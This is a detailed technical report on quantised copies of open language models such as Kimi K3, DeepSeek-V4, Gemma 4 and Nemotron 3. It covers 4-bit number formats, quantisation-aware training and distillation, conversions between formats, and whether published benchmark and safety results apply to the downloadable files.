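Moonshot took the card's scores on SciCode (scientific programming) and AA-LCR (questions about long documents) from Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, as they stood on 23 July. Moonshot had promised to publish the weights by 27 July, so Artificial Analysis may well have tested the company's online service, where outsiders cannot inspect the weights.

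The best evidence that the published scores apply to the download comes from NVIDIA (2026), which ran the original K3 checkpoint as the baseline for its own conversion. It got 93.2% on GPQA Diamond, 58.4% on SciCode and 74.4% on AA-LCR. All three are about 0.3 points below Moonshot's scores, which suggests that any difference in precision had little effect on these tests. NVIDIA could not reproduce two other scores. It got 75.0% on MMMU-Pro, a test with images, against Moonshot's 81.6%, and 80.3% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of command-line tasks, against Moonshot's 88.3%. Moonshot used its own agent software for Terminal-Bench, which may explain part of that gap.

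Moonshot changed its description of the K3 tests between the launch post and the model card. The post says that all the tests used a top-p of 1.0, which lets the model choose from every possible next token. The card says that single-step tests used 0.95, which excludes the least likely tokens. But both report the same scores for GPQA Diamond and MMMU-Pro, so Moonshot probably corrected the description without repeating the tests.

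### DeepSeek-V4: sampling with the deployed weights

DeepSeek gives a fuller account of its method in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on preview versions of V4-Pro and the smaller V4-Flash. During post-training, DeepSeek used MXFP4 for the expert weights and for part of the indexer, the component that selects which earlier parts of a long text the model attends to. It also cut the indexer's scores from 32 bits to 16, which doubled the speed of the selection step. That step still found 99.7% of the entries it should have.

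For the expert weights, DeepSeek adds one step to the usual QAT procedure. After rounding the master weights to MXFP4, the software converts the rounded values to FP8, an 8-bit format, for the forward pass.

DeepSeek included the FP8 conversion so that it could reuse its existing training software. The conversion is lossless, even though MXFP4 has a scale for every 32 weights and DeepSeek's FP8 format has only one for each 128 × 128 square. For example, if a square's scale is 0.125 and an MXFP4 block inside it has a scale of 0.25, a weight stored as 6 in that block has a value of 1.5. FP8 stores that weight as 12, since 12 × 0.125 is 1.5, and it can do this because its range extends well beyond the 4-bit maximum of 6. The conversion would lose information only if the scales within a square differed by a factor of thousands, and DeepSeek checked that its weights' scales stay within that limit.

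DeepSeek uses actual 4-bit weights, instead of simulating the rounding, when the model writes its answers during reinforcement learning. It claims that the model's behaviour during this sampling is therefore "fully consistent with online deployment". V4's post-training ends by distilling more than ten specialist models into one, and DeepSeek applied QAT to those specialists as well.

The claim covers DeepSeek's own service, which runs on the company's own software. That software includes routines designed to give bit-for-bit identical results however the server groups requests. Other software may use the same weights but compute with them differently. For example, one of the commands NVIDIA (2026) recommends for running its copy of V4-Flash includes an option to store the indexer's data in 4 bits. Without that option, the indexer may run at a different precision from the one DeepSeek trained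 with.

DeepSeek describes the sampling settings, length limits and tools for its benchmark tests in detail, but does not state the number format. As with K3, the tests most likely used the 4-bit weights. The scores are also for the preview versions, and DeepSeek has since released new weights as V4-Flash-0731 and V4-Pro-0813. NVIDIA measured 91.5% on GPQA Diamond for the new V4-Flash, compared with DeepSeek's 88.1% for the preview. The old results are therefore not a reliable guide to the new versions, even if the number format is the same.

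### When only one side uses rounded weights

In reinforcement learning, the program that writes the answers (the sampler) is usually separate from the one that trains on them (the trainer). The training method assumes that both give each token the same probability, or corrects for small differences. Random differences mostly cancel over a long answer, but even tiny ones can add up if they are consistently in the same direction. If the trainer's log-probability for each token is 0.001 lower than the sampler's, the total difference over 10,000 tokens is 10. The trainer's probability for the whole answer is then lower than the sampler's by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

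LMSYS's *Squeezing 1TB Model Rollout into a Single H200* describes experiments with an INT4 method modelled on K2 Thinking's. The developers measured the average absolute difference in log-probability between the trainer and the sampler. With the rounding on both sides, it stayed close to the level of a run entirely in bf16. They then removed the rounding from one side at a time:

- With QAT in training and bf16 weights in sampling, the difference was much larger, even though the sampler was using more precise weights.
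- With ordinary training and INT4 weights in sampling, it fluctuated and grew as training continued.

LMSYS attributes the first result to QAT adjusting the master weights to compensate for the rounding. If the sampler then skips the rounding, the compensation becomes an error. The experiment shows that a developer who uses QAT ends up with two noticeably different models, the master weights and the rounded version. It measured only how far apart the two sides were, so it does not show that the unrounded weights were worse at any task. The missing statements for K3 and DeepSeek-V4 matter because, if the developer tested the master weights and released the rounded ones, the scores would be for a model that nobody can download. Unpacking K2 Thinking to bf16 does not cause this problem, because the unpacked weights are still the rounded ones.

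LMSYS also compared full training runs on K2 Thinking and on Alibaba's Qwen3-235B. AIME 2024 scores changed in much the same way during training whether the sampler used INT4, FP8 or bf16. In separate measurements on two Qwen3 models, INT4 sampling matched the trainer better than FP8 sampling did, even though INT4 has half as many bits. This may be because the FP8 set-up also rounded the activations, while the INT4 set-up left them in bf16.

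K3 appears to tolerate a mismatch better than LMSYS's second experiment would suggest. Feng and Bertoncini (2026) trained the model in bf16 for Applied Compute, a company that sells fine-tuning. In *Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3*, they report that the KL divergence between trainer and sampler was about the same with an MXFP4 sampler as with a bf16 one. They hypothesise that this is because K3 has relatively little to round. Of the 104 billion weights it uses for each token, 49 billion (47%) are in low precision, compared with about 97% in GLM 5.2, another large open model. Moonshot's QAT may also have helped, since K3's expert weights, like those of gpt-oss, start exactly on the MXFP4 grid.

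A more serious problem in Feng and Bertoncini's runs had nothing to do with the number format. To save time, the serving software multiplied two sets of weights together when it first loaded the model, and it went on using the old product after training had changed both. This silently corrupted the model's answers until they found it. (Moonshot has its own tests for companies that host Kimi.)

LMSYS (2026) fine-tuned K3 with LoRA, a method that trains small additional matrices and leaves the original 4-bit weights unchanged. In a 12-hour run, the score on AIME 2024 rose from 43.3% to 76.7% (13 to 23 of the 30 problems). The starting score is surprisingly low, given that the older K2 Thinking scored 94.5% on the 2025 problems. A tight limit on answer length might explain it, in which case part of the gain could come from learning to write shorter answers. LoRA avoids rounding the weights a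 second time, but the original weights and the new matrices together make a new model that needs its own tests.

### From one 4-bit grid to another

Like most conversions of gpt-oss, converting K2 Thinking from INT4 to MXFP4 changes some of the weights, because the two formats allow different values. LMSYS's version of INT4 uses the whole numbers from −7 to 7, but MXFP4 has no 5 or 7. If both formats use the same scale, 7 becomes 6, and 5, which is halfway between 4 and 6, becomes 4 under the usual rounding rule for ties.

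The software sets each INT4 scale so that the largest weight in the group maps to 7 or −7. Every group therefore has at least one weight at 7 or −7, and the conversion makes that weight a seventh smaller if the scale is unchanged.

The scale usually has to change as well, because an MXFP4 scale must be a power of two and an INT4 scale need not be. For example, if a group has an INT4 scale of 0.05 and its largest weight is 0.35, the basic MXFP4 rule gives it a scale of 0.0625.

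| Value in the INT4 file | Original weight | Divided by 0.0625 | Value on the MXFP4 grid | Weight after conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.0625 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 0.09375 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 2.4 | 2 | 0.125 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 3.2 | 3 | 0.1875 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 4.0 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 0.30 | 4.8 | 4 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 0.35 | 5.6 | 6 | 0.375 |

Only the weight stored as 5 keeps its value, and the weight stored as 6 now has the same value. QAT trained the model to work with the left-hand values, so it may not work as well with the right-hand ones.

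Conversion in the other direction can lose more, especially if the groups also become larger. VESSL's *Kimi-K3-W4AFP8*, a copy of K3 from a cloud company, changes the experts from MXFP4 in blocks of 32 to INT4 in groups of 128, so four blocks that had separate scales now share one. Suppose one block has a scale of 1 and a largest value of 6, and its neighbour has a scale of 0.25. Mapping the 6 to 7, the largest INT4 value, makes the INT4 step about 0.86. The neighbour's seven non-zero magnitudes, which run from 0.125 to 1.5, then round to 0, 0.86 or 1.71. VESSL made the conversion for speed, and on the same 16 H200 chips the INT4 copy generated 17.9% more text per second than the original.

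Converting MXFP4 to NVFP4 can leave the weights unchanged, because both formats use the same grid of 4-bit values. When NVIDIA converted V4-Flash-0731, it copied the 4-bit values and replaced each scale covering 32 weights with two scales, each covering 16. NVIDIA calls this conversion lossless. The converted file is slightly larger because it has twice as many scales.

The computation still changes, because NVIDIA's copy rounds the activations for the routed experts to 4 bits, while DeepSeek designed the model to multiply 4-bit weights by 8-bit activations. Between 4 and 8, DeepSeek's FP8 format has eight evenly spaced values (4, 4.5, 5 and so on), but the 4-bit format has only 4 and 6. QAT prepared the experts for rounded weights but not for activations this coarse. NVIDIA set the activation scales using the 64 short calibration texts mentioned earlier, which came from news articles and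 a collection of conversations.

NVIDIA made its NVFP4 copy of K3 without calibration text and fixed the activation scale at 1.0. It also converted weights in the attention layers to FP8, although Moonshot had left these layers in bf16. The copy needs a software patch that NVIDIA supplies with the weights. The patch includes a correction to a scale used in the expert layers. Anyone who loads the weights without the patch may get different results from NVIDIA's.

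A copy can differ from the original even if both are labelled MXFP4. AMD's *Kimi K3 Quark MXFP4 AttnFP8* describes a version of K3 with MXFP4 activations, whereas the original uses MXFP8. AMD also rounds the shared experts, which process every token, to MXFP4 and the attention layers to FP8. Moonshot's checkpoint keeps both in bf16, along with everything else except the routed experts. The copy's name indicates the change to the attention layers but not the change to the activations.

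### How well the converted copies score

NVIDIA tested its copies of K3, V4-Flash and V4-Pro-0813 (NVIDIA, 2026) against the originals on six benchmarks each. VESSL tested its INT4 copy of K3 on four benchmarks, but compared the results with published scores instead of running the original. Each cell in the table gives the original's score, then the copy's, in per cent. The ranges in brackets are VESSL's and cover two standard errors; NVIDIA gives no ranges.

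| Test | K3 to NVFP4 (NVIDIA) | K3 to INT4 (VESSL) | V4-Flash to NVFP4 (NVIDIA) | V4-Pro to NVFP4 (NVIDIA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond, science questions | 93.21 → 92.77 | 93.5 → 92.9 (±3.6) | 91.5 → 91.5 | 88.51 → 88.42 |
| AA-LCR, long documents | 74.40 → 74.93 | 74.7 → 82.0 (±7.7) | 72.1 → 71.8 | 68.67 → 69.33 |
| SciCode, scientific programming | 58.38 → 58.58 | 58.7 → 56.9 (±5.8) | 51.7 → 52.1 | 53.45 → 53.75 |
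| τ²-Bench Telecom, customer service | 80.63 → 79.83 | – | 98.7 → 97.9 | 96.49 → 98.25 |
| MMMU-Pro, questions with images | 75.00 → 75.06 | 81.6 → 80.3 (±1.9) | – | – |
| IFBench, following instructions | – | – | 75.8 → 75.5 | 76.53 → 75.68 |
| Terminal-Bench, command-line tasks | 80.34 → 80.20 | – | 74.7 → 73.7 | 51.39 → 50.69 |

(The V4-Pro column uses Terminal-Bench Hard; the other two use version 2.1.)

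NVIDIA's results suggest that 4-bit activations do not seriously damage these models. Across 18 pairs of scores, the score fell in ten, rose in seven and stayed the same in one. The largest fall was 1.0 point, and the average change was less than 0.1.

These tests cannot reliably detect small losses. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions, so if each model answers them once, chance can easily produce a difference of up to about 5 points. NVIDIA ran four of the six V4-Pro tests only once. The V4-Pro copy's gain of 1.76 points in customer service is equivalent to solving 112 of 114 tasks instead of 110. NVIDIA labels the V4-Pro baseline FP8, even though DeepSeek describes the expert weights as 4-bit. The label may reflect DeepSeek's lossless conversion from FP4 to FP8, but NVIDIA does not explain it in the model card.

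VESSL is more open about uncertainty, but its ranges cover only chance variation in its own run. The published scores it uses for comparison also have errors, and VESSL acknowledges that they were produced with different test software. It also warns against treating the 7.3-point rise on AA-LCR as an improvement, because another model graded the answers and VESSL had not checked its grading against a control run. Without a run of the original model under the same conditions, readers cannot tell how much of a score difference comes from the conversion and how much from the test.

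AMD reports only one test of its copy. On GSM8K, a set of 1,319 school mathematics problems, the score fell from 96.82% to 96.36%, a difference of six problems. Many more answers could have changed, since gains and losses cancel out. School mathematics is also a poor test for K3, which Moonshot built for long programming and research tasks. AMD's instructions limit answers to 2,048 tokens, so the test could hardly detect errors that build up over tens of thousands. The instructions also specify emulating the 4-bit arithmetic in software instead of using the chip's own circuits. The results table and test commands name the model Kimi-K3-Quark-MXFP4, without the "AttnFP8" in the page title, so it is unclear whether the score belongs to the file on offer.

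None of these copies comes with a test of refusals or jailbreaks. The published comparisons could support using NVIDIA's copy of V4-Flash for scientific programming, but they give no direct evidence on whether it refuses the same dangerous requests as the original.

### Borrowed scores

Some publishers of copies run no tests and repeat the original's results. For example, AxionML's model card for its MXFP8 version of Kimi K2.5, which came between K2 Thinking and K3, has a table of scores for coding, tool use and other tasks. Below the table, AxionML explains that the scores come from Moonshot's card for the original model and that it expects the conversion to reduce accuracy by less than 0.5%.

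That prediction may well be right, since NVIDIA found that 8-bit rounding works well for most language models. But AxionML gives no measurement to support it, and a reader who skips the note would think the table shows test results for the copy. The scores also need checking, because the card lists 65.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in real software, while Moonshot had reported 71.3% for the older K2 Thinking.

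VESSL's page also reprints Moonshot's full table, but places it after VESSL's own four results, under a heading that identifies it as the original model's card. Readers can therefore tell which scores belong to the copy.

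## Gemma and Nemotron: quantised copies that developers make of their own models

Google and NVIDIA release open models in bf16 and also publish their own quantised versions. These copies come from the people who know the model best, but the scores published under the model's name may still have been measured on the bf16 version. OpenAI avoided this problem with gpt-oss by releasing only the 4-bit version it had tested.

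### Gemma 3: quality claims with one figure

Google released Gemma 3, a family of open models with up to 27 billion weights, in March 2025 and added versions made with quantisation-aware training (QAT) a month later. *Gemma 3 QAT Models* (Yvinec and Culliton, 2025) describes training the quantised model for about 5,000 steps to match the original's probabilities. Google calls this QAT, but the method is closer to quantisation-aware distillation (QAD) because the original model served as the teacher.

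The main target was Q4_0, a GGUF format that stores weights as 4-bit integers in blocks of 32. Each block also has a 16-bit scale, so the format uses an average of 4.5 bits per weight. The largest model's weights shrank from 54 GB to 14.1 GB, small enough to fit on a high-end gaming graphics card.

Google gave only one figure for quality, based on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text. Rounding raises perplexity, and Google reports that its quantisation-aware training (QAT) cut the increase by 54%. If the original scored 10.0 and ordinary rounding raised that to 10.5, for example, the QAT version would score 10.23. Google did not publish the actual scores, so readers cannot tell how large the remaining increase was.

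The announcement also has a chart titled "Chatbot Arena Elo Score - Gemma 3 QAT", which ranks models by how often people prefer their answers. Yvinec and Culliton write below the chart that it "uses BF16 for a fair comparison", so Gemma 3's rating is for the original model, despite the title.

### Gemma 4: several files and one set of scores

Google followed the same pattern with Gemma 4, which comes in five sizes from E2B, a model for phones, to one with 31 billion weights. Lacombe and Sanseviero (2026), in *Gemma 4 QAT models*, announced the QAT checkpoints on 5 June 2026. Google's documentation lists four kinds of download:

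- GGUF files in Q4_0, for llama.cpp and similar programs.
- Files for server software such as vLLM, with 4-bit weights and 16-bit activations. Google offers these for every size except the 26-billion-weight mixture-of-experts model.
- Mobile files for the two smallest models, with a mixture of 2-bit and 4-bit weights and 8-bit activations.
- "Unquantised" QAT checkpoints, which contain 16-bit weights from the QAT run, for people who want to convert them to other formats.

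Google claims that these models preserve "similar quality to bfloat16", a phrase that Android Authority's *The latest Gemma 4 models use a training trick* repeats. In the documentation, Google goes further and says that QAT models perform "nearly identically" to their high-precision baselines. *Gemma 4 QAT vs non-QAT* (3h4x, 2026) points out that Google gave no new figure for Gemma 4 to replace the 54%. 3h4x also assumes that Google reused the Gemma 3 recipe. That is plausible, but Google has not disclosed the training data or the amount of computation.

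Google is more candid about the remaining loss in a related model, which converts text, images and other media into lists of numbers for uses such as search. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) reports that distilling the quantised version from the frozen original narrowed the quality gap on some tests, but does not claim that this closed it.

Google's Gemma 4 model card on Hugging Face does not specify the number format of the models behind its benchmark results. The card states that "Evaluation results marked in the table are for instruction-tuned models." This excludes the base models, which Google has not trained to follow instructions, but an instruction-tuned model can be in 16-bit or 4-bit format.

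The benchmark scores in Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) almost certainly come from the original bf16 checkpoints. The report gives one score per model size on each benchmark, such as 84.3% on GPQA Diamond for the 31-billion-weight model. The quantised files of a given size differ from one another and would not all get the same score. The only table that lists the original and quantised checkpoints separately compares their memory use, which falls from 64.0 to 19.2 GB for the 31-billion-weight model.

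The lack of separate scores matters most for the mobile files. leok7v's *Model Card for gemma-4-E2B-it (QAT, GGUF)* lists the precision of each part of the mobile E2B model. The attention layers are in 4 bits, but the feed-forward parts of the last 20 of its 35 layers are in 2 bits, which allow only four values per block or channel. Rounding to 2 bits can seriously damage a model even after further training. In *QUASAR*, Counathe, Athiwaratkun and colleagues (2026) rounded a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 reasoning model to 2 bits and used standard QAD to repair it. After the repair, its average score on eight tests was 20.5%, down from 68.4% for the original. Google's mixture of 2 and 4 bits should lose less, but nobody can infer the mobile model's performance from the bf16 score.

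### An outside test of Google's copies

Counathe and colleagues also tested Google's QAT versions of Gemma 4 E4B, the second-smallest model, against the bf16 original. For comparison, they rounded the original to Q4_0 both plainly and with an importance matrix (imatrix), which llama.cpp calculates from sample text to identify the weights that need the most accurate rounding. The table gives scores in per cent.

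| Test | Original (bf16) | Google QAT, GGUF | Google QAT, server INT4 | PTQ with imatrix | Plain rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics | 40.9 | 35.9 | 33.3 | 40.1 | 32.8 |
| HMMT 2026, competition mathematics | 32.8 | 29.0 | 28.6 | 28.3 | 18.8 |
| SuperGPQA, graduate-level knowledge | 42.1 | 40.8 | 39.7 | 40.9 | 36.5 |
| OJBench, competitive programming | 21.6 | 19.4 | 17.7 | 19.0 | 14.2 |
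| MRCR at 64,000 tokens or more, finding details in long conversations | 15.4 | 9.4 | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.1 |
| LongProc, procedures with long outputs | 56.7 | 57.8 | 51.1 | 46.2 | 39.0 |
| RULER, retrieval from long texts | 89.7 | 89.3 | 89.6 | 88.9 | 83.8 |
| Average of all ten tests | 38.1 | 35.6 | 34.0 | 35.2 | 30.6 |

Google's training clearly helps. Plain rounding to Q4_0 lowers scores by 7.5 points on average, while Google's GGUF file lowers them by only 2.5. But "nearly identically" is too strong for this model. Google's copy lost 5 points on AIME and more than a third of the original's score on the longest MRCR conversations, and it chose the same most likely token as the original only 90.6% of the time.

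Google's QAT file beats the imatrix copy by only 0.4 points on average, and that lead comes entirely from LongProc. Without LongProc, the imatrix copy averages 34.0% and Google's file 33.2%. The imatrix copy is also slightly closer to the original by KL divergence (0.067 against 0.088). For E4B in Q4_0, an outsider with a good PTQ method can therefore come about as close to the original as Google did with QAT.

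These results call for some caution because Counathe and colleagues were promoting their own QAT method, and all four are affiliated with Together AI, a company that serves open models. Their average also includes three overlapping versions of MRCR, which gives that test extra weight. Larger Gemma models may well lose less, since small models are usually more sensitive to 4-bit rounding.

Results for Google's GGUF QAT file also may not apply to its server QAT file. Both use 4.5 bits per weight, and Google lists them in the same Q4_0 collection, but their average scores differ by 1.6 points. Chance, the serving software and the parts of the model that each format leaves unrounded may each explain some of the difference.

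### Different starting weights for further copies

Google recommends that people who need another format start from the unquantised QAT checkpoint. Its weights are 16-bit, like the original's, but QAT has changed them. Google has offered such checkpoints since Gemma 3, when it described them in its *gemma 3 qat* collection as suitable for "quantizing while retaining similar quality to half precision".

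If QAT moves a weight from 0.46 to 0.44, a 4-bit grid with steps of 0.1 rounds the original weight to 0.5 and the QAT weight to 0.4. Two people could therefore convert "Gemma 4 31B" to Q4_0 with the same program and get different models, depending on which checkpoint they downloaded. The unquantised QAT checkpoint, run in bf16, is also a different model from the original, so Google's benchmark scores do not automatically apply to it.

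QAT weights are also less suited to a grid they were not trained on. If the new grid has steps of 0.12, the weight of 0.44 rounds to 0.48, but training prepared the rest of the model for 0.4. Nekochu, who converted the 31-billion-weight QAT model to NF4 (a 4-bit format with unevenly spaced values), warns that the conversion keeps only part of the benefit of QAT.

Third parties have used both starting points:

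- NVIDIA's *Gemma 4 31B IT NVFP4* is a copy that links to Google's original model card and appears to use the original weights. NVIDIA is a third party here, and its page warns that NVIDIA does not own or develop the model.
- A page on FriendliAI, a model-hosting company's website, offers an NVFP4 copy made from the QAT weights. The page reprints Google's statement about similar quality to bfloat16, although Google wrote that about its own formats.
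- Another copy on FriendliAI uses plain rounding of the original weights, in groups of 128. It takes up 7.74 GB, compared with 10.26 GB for Google's QAT server file, which uses groups of 32. Most of the saving comes from the unrounded parts, which take up about 2.1 GB in the copy and 4.1 GB in Google's file.

Google's quantised files can be converted to another format without quantising the weights again. leok7v copied the integers in the mobile E2B file directly into GGUF, so the only numerical change was storing each block's scale in 16 bits instead of 32. Such a copy stays much closer to Google's file than one that recalculates every weight.

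### How NVIDIA quantised Nemotron 3 Ultra

NVIDIA released Nemotron 3 Ultra in bf16 and in 4-bit NVFP4, according to its technical report, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). It made the 4-bit version by applying post-training quantisation (PTQ) to the finished model, so users need evidence that the two match. NVIDIA used NVFP4 arithmetic in pretraining, but the 4-bit checkpoint did not come straight out of training, unlike Inkling 2 Small's.

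Ultra combines attention layers with Mamba layers, which carry a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier token. NVIDIA chose a precision for each part according to how sensitive it was:

| Part of the model | bf16 version | NVFP4 version |
|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 16 bits | 4 bits |
| Shared experts and the main Mamba matrices | 16 bits | 8 bits |
| Attention, embeddings, output layer and the layers that draft several tokens at once | 16 bits | 16 bits |
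| Stored attention data for earlier tokens | 16 bits | 8 bits |
| Running Mamba summary | 32 bits | 16 bits |

The last two rows describe data that the model stores while it runs. Rounding this data matters most in long conversations, because the model keeps reusing the rounded values. NVIDIA uses stochastic rounding for the Mamba summary, presumably because the model updates it at every token.

NVIDIA compared three methods of setting the experts' scales, at about 5 bits per weight. It judged them by median recovery, the median across benchmarks of the quantised model's score divided by the original's. Setting each scale from the block's largest weight gave 96.8%, minimising squared error gave 98.4%, and four-over-six gave 98.5%. NVIDIA chose four-over-six, though its lead of 0.1 points over squared error is too small to mean much.

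NVIDIA describes Ultra's NVFP4 version as matching bf16 "across nearly every benchmark". That is generous, because the median recovery is 98.5%, so half the benchmarks kept 98.5% or less of the original score. At that recovery, an original score of 80% falls to 78.8%. The median also doesn't show how large the worst losses are.

The technical report's opening chart compares the model's accuracy and speed with those of other models. The caption gives NVFP4, a 4-bit format, as the format for the speeds, but doesn't give one for the accuracy scores. Those scores may come from a different version of the model, so someone who wants the advertised speed would need to look for the accuracy of the 4-bit version.

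### Gains and losses on individual benchmarks

NVIDIA gives a more detailed comparison for Nemotron 3 Super, a smaller model with 120 billion weights. It tried four PTQ methods and published the scores in per cent:

| Method | MMLU-Pro, knowledge and reasoning | GPQA, science | LiveCodeBench, programming | AA-LCR, long documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (bf16) | 83.49 | 79.92 | 72.91 | 53.00 |
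| Scales from the largest value | 82.99 | 79.29 | 70.18 | 55.50 |
| Scales that minimise error in the weights | 83.31 | 79.92 | 71.37 | 56.75 |
| Scales that minimise error in layer outputs | 83.05 | 78.98 | 71.00 | 57.06 |
| GPTQ | 83.11 | 80.05 | 69.79 | 57.87 |

Knowledge and science scores hardly changed. Under every method, programming scores fell by 1.5 to 3.1 points and long-document scores rose by 2.5 to 4.9 points. Rounding is unlikely to make a model better at reading long documents. All four copies were compared with the same baseline, so the original probably scored low on that test by chance. It could also have scored high on programming by chance, which would exaggerate the losses.

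NVIDIA used an automatic search to choose the final precision of each part of Nemotron 3 Super. The software estimated how much rounding each part would harm the model, then assigned each part 4, 8 or 16 bits within a budget averaging 4.75 bits per weight. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that the quantised model has a median accuracy of 99.8% relative to the bf16 version.

Going from 8 bits to 4 barely changed the scores of a smaller model that also handles images, video and audio. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) compares the 8-bit and 4-bit versions with bf16 on 25 benchmarks and finds a median drop of less than 1% for each. The average change was −0.37 points for the 8-bit version and −0.40 for the 4-bit one. As with Ultra, NVIDIA kept the more sensitive parts at higher precision, so this result does not apply to copies that round everything to 4 bits.

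### One file that computes in two ways

Ultra's NVFP4 file runs with 4-bit activations on Blackwell chips (a mode called W4A4) and with 16-bit activations on Hopper chips (W4A16). The serving software chooses the mode automatically, so many users will not know which they are using.

Suppose a routed expert multiplies a weight of 3 by an activation of 2.4, and both scales are 1. On Hopper, the software expands the weight to 16 bits and keeps the activation in 16 bits, so the product is about 7.2. Blackwell first rounds the activation to the 4-bit grid, which turns 2.4 into 2 and gives a product of 6. Many such errors cancel out when a layer adds thousands of products, but the totals still differ slightly, sometimes enough to change the next token.

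Rounding the activations is also harder to prepare for. The weights are fixed, so NVIDIA can spend hours searching for good scales, but the activations depend on the user's prompt, so the chip has to round them while the model runs. NVIDIA uses the four-over-six method only for Ultra's weights and ordinary NVFP4 scaling for the activations.

NVIDIA rejected an 8-bit version for Hopper, even though the chip can do 8-bit arithmetic, because the larger weights would leave too little memory for the layers that draft several tokens at once. Hopper, the older chip, therefore uses the more precise activations for reasons of memory and speed.

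### Nemotron 3.5 Lightning: repairing a copy with distillation

*Developing Nemotron 3.5 Lightning NVFP4 with QAD Using NVIDIA Model Optimizer* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes how NVIDIA quantised Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, a model with 30 billion weights. NVIDIA first used PTQ to round the finished model to 4-bit weights with 16-bit activations, then trained that copy with quantisation-aware distillation (QAD), using the bf16 model as the teacher.

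NVIDIA tried QAD on two intermediate checkpoints that it had rounded aggressively, to 21.19 GB each. Median recovery rose from 96.33% to 99.72% on one and from 95.84% to 98.53% on the other, with no change in file size. This removed about 92% and 65% of the median shortfall, respectively. These figures come from a summary on NVIDIA's page that the company labels as AI-generated and advises readers to verify.

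Quantisation did less damage to the released Lightning file, which NVIDIA rounded more cautiously, from 66 GB to 22 GB. The same summary gives a median recovery of 99.24% from PTQ alone. QAD still improved results on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and SWE-bench Multilingual, which both require long sequences of actions. The much larger improvements from QAD were measured on intermediate checkpoints, not on the file people download.

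Counathe and colleagues provide evidence from outside NVIDIA that QAD can be especially useful for long answers. They converted Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-weight model, to NVFP4 with 4-bit activations. Its average score on ten difficult tests fell from 60.9% to 39.4% with GPTQ, but only to 52.6% with standard QAD. The GPTQ copy often failed to finish long answers, even though its KL divergence from the original was slightly lower than the QAD copy's (0.029 against 0.033). The divergence may not have reflected these failures because they measured it on existing texts, where a model never has to continue from its own mistakes.

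The benefit did not extend to the older Qwen3-8B, where GPTQ averaged 37.5% and standard QAD 36.6%, compared with 41.3% for the original. A developer therefore needs to test both quantised versions before choosing one to release.

QAD does not necessarily need much data. Counathe and colleagues used about 600 million tokens and five hours of training to make their own 4-bit copy of Gemma 4 E4B, which scored 1.8 points higher on average than Google's server version. The choice of text matters because the student is trained to match the teacher only on that text. If it contains few dangerous requests, the training can do little to repair damage to refusals.

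NVIDIA has since used QAD alongside PTQ in its work on a larger model, Nemotron 3.5 Super. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the company reports a median recovery of 99.62% over 36 benchmarks for the NVFP4 version that users download. But up to 17 of the 36 scores could be much lower without changing the median, so a user with a particular task in mind needs the individual results.

### Safety tests on the quantised copies

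Neither developer appears to have published a repeat of its safety tests on its own quantised copies. Google's technical report came out a month after the Gemma 4 QAT checkpoints. Its safety section covers text and image prompts, and states that "across all model sizes, the models produced minimal policy violations". The section does not mention number formats or name any QAT checkpoint, so Google probably tested the originals.

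The section also gives no violation rates, so anyone outside Google who ran a similar set of prompts on a QAT file would have no published figure to compare their results with. Google may have tested the QAT checkpoints internally, but users cannot rely on results it has not released.

NVIDIA's published comparisons of its NVFP4 and bf16 models mostly cover knowledge, reasoning, programming and agent tasks. There appears to be no published refusal or jailbreak result for an NVFP4 Nemotron checkpoint. Yet NVIDIA included safety in the post-training of both Ultra and Nemotron 3.5 Super, so it rounded the weights after training the models when to refuse.

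A high median recovery does not show that those refusals survived. In the LMSYS experiment with gpt-oss, PTQ undid much more of a newly trained reduction in refusals than of another new skill. Because that training made the model refuse less, and gpt-oss is a different model, the result does not predict what happened to Nemotron. But it is a good reason to check, and both developers could do so fairly easily because they already have the prompts and a way to grade the answers.

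## Community GGUF builds: accuracy loss and changed answers

Volunteers and small companies make most of the GGUF builds that people run on their own computers, and a popular model soon has dozens. For example, oobabooga's *Qwen 3.6 27B GGUF Quality Benchmark* (2026) compares 87 builds from seven uploaders, all of a single Alibaba model.

Alibaba released a newer model, Qwen4-35B-A3B, on 4 December 2026, according to IT之家's *阿里开源 Qwen4-35B-A3B 模型*. Unsloth, a company that publishes GGUF builds and fine-tuning software, offers versions from about 10 GB at 1 bit per weight to 40.5 GB at 8 bits. Those sizes, from Unsloth's *Qwen4 35B-A3B*, leave out a large lookup table that can stay on disk. No independent measurements of these builds appear to exist yet. Uploaders have measured the older Qwen3.5-35B-A3B much more thoroughly. It is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 3 billion of its 35 billion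 weights for each token.

### How an uploader makes a build

The uploader first converts the developer's checkpoint into a 16-bit GGUF file, which also contains the chat template and the tokenizer (the part that splits text into tokens). The next step is to choose a format for each tensor and round the weights. llama.cpp offers several kinds of format:

- Q4_0, which Google uses for its QAT files, and similar formats are simple and fast, but crude.
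- K-quants, such as Q4_K, organise the blocks into larger super-blocks. Q4_K takes up 4.5 bits per weight, the same as Q4_0, and usually rounds more accurately.
- IQ formats, such as IQ2_XXS, look values up in fixed tables instead of using an evenly spaced grid. They preserve more quality for their size, but Unsloth's *Qwen3.5 GGUF Benchmarks* puts the cost at 5–10% of the model's speed.

A label such as Q4_K_M refers to a mixture of formats, because some tensors tolerate rounding much better than others. Unsloth tried 121 combinations on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. Two of the three matrices in each expert worked well at 3 bits, and the third was slightly more sensitive. The attention layers and the output of the Mamba layers were far more sensitive, and rounding the Mamba output saved hardly any space. AesSedai's *Qwen3.5-35B-A3B-GGUF* describes a Q4_K_M build that follows this pattern, with 4 bits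 for two of the expert matrices, 5 bits for the third and 8 bits for everything else.

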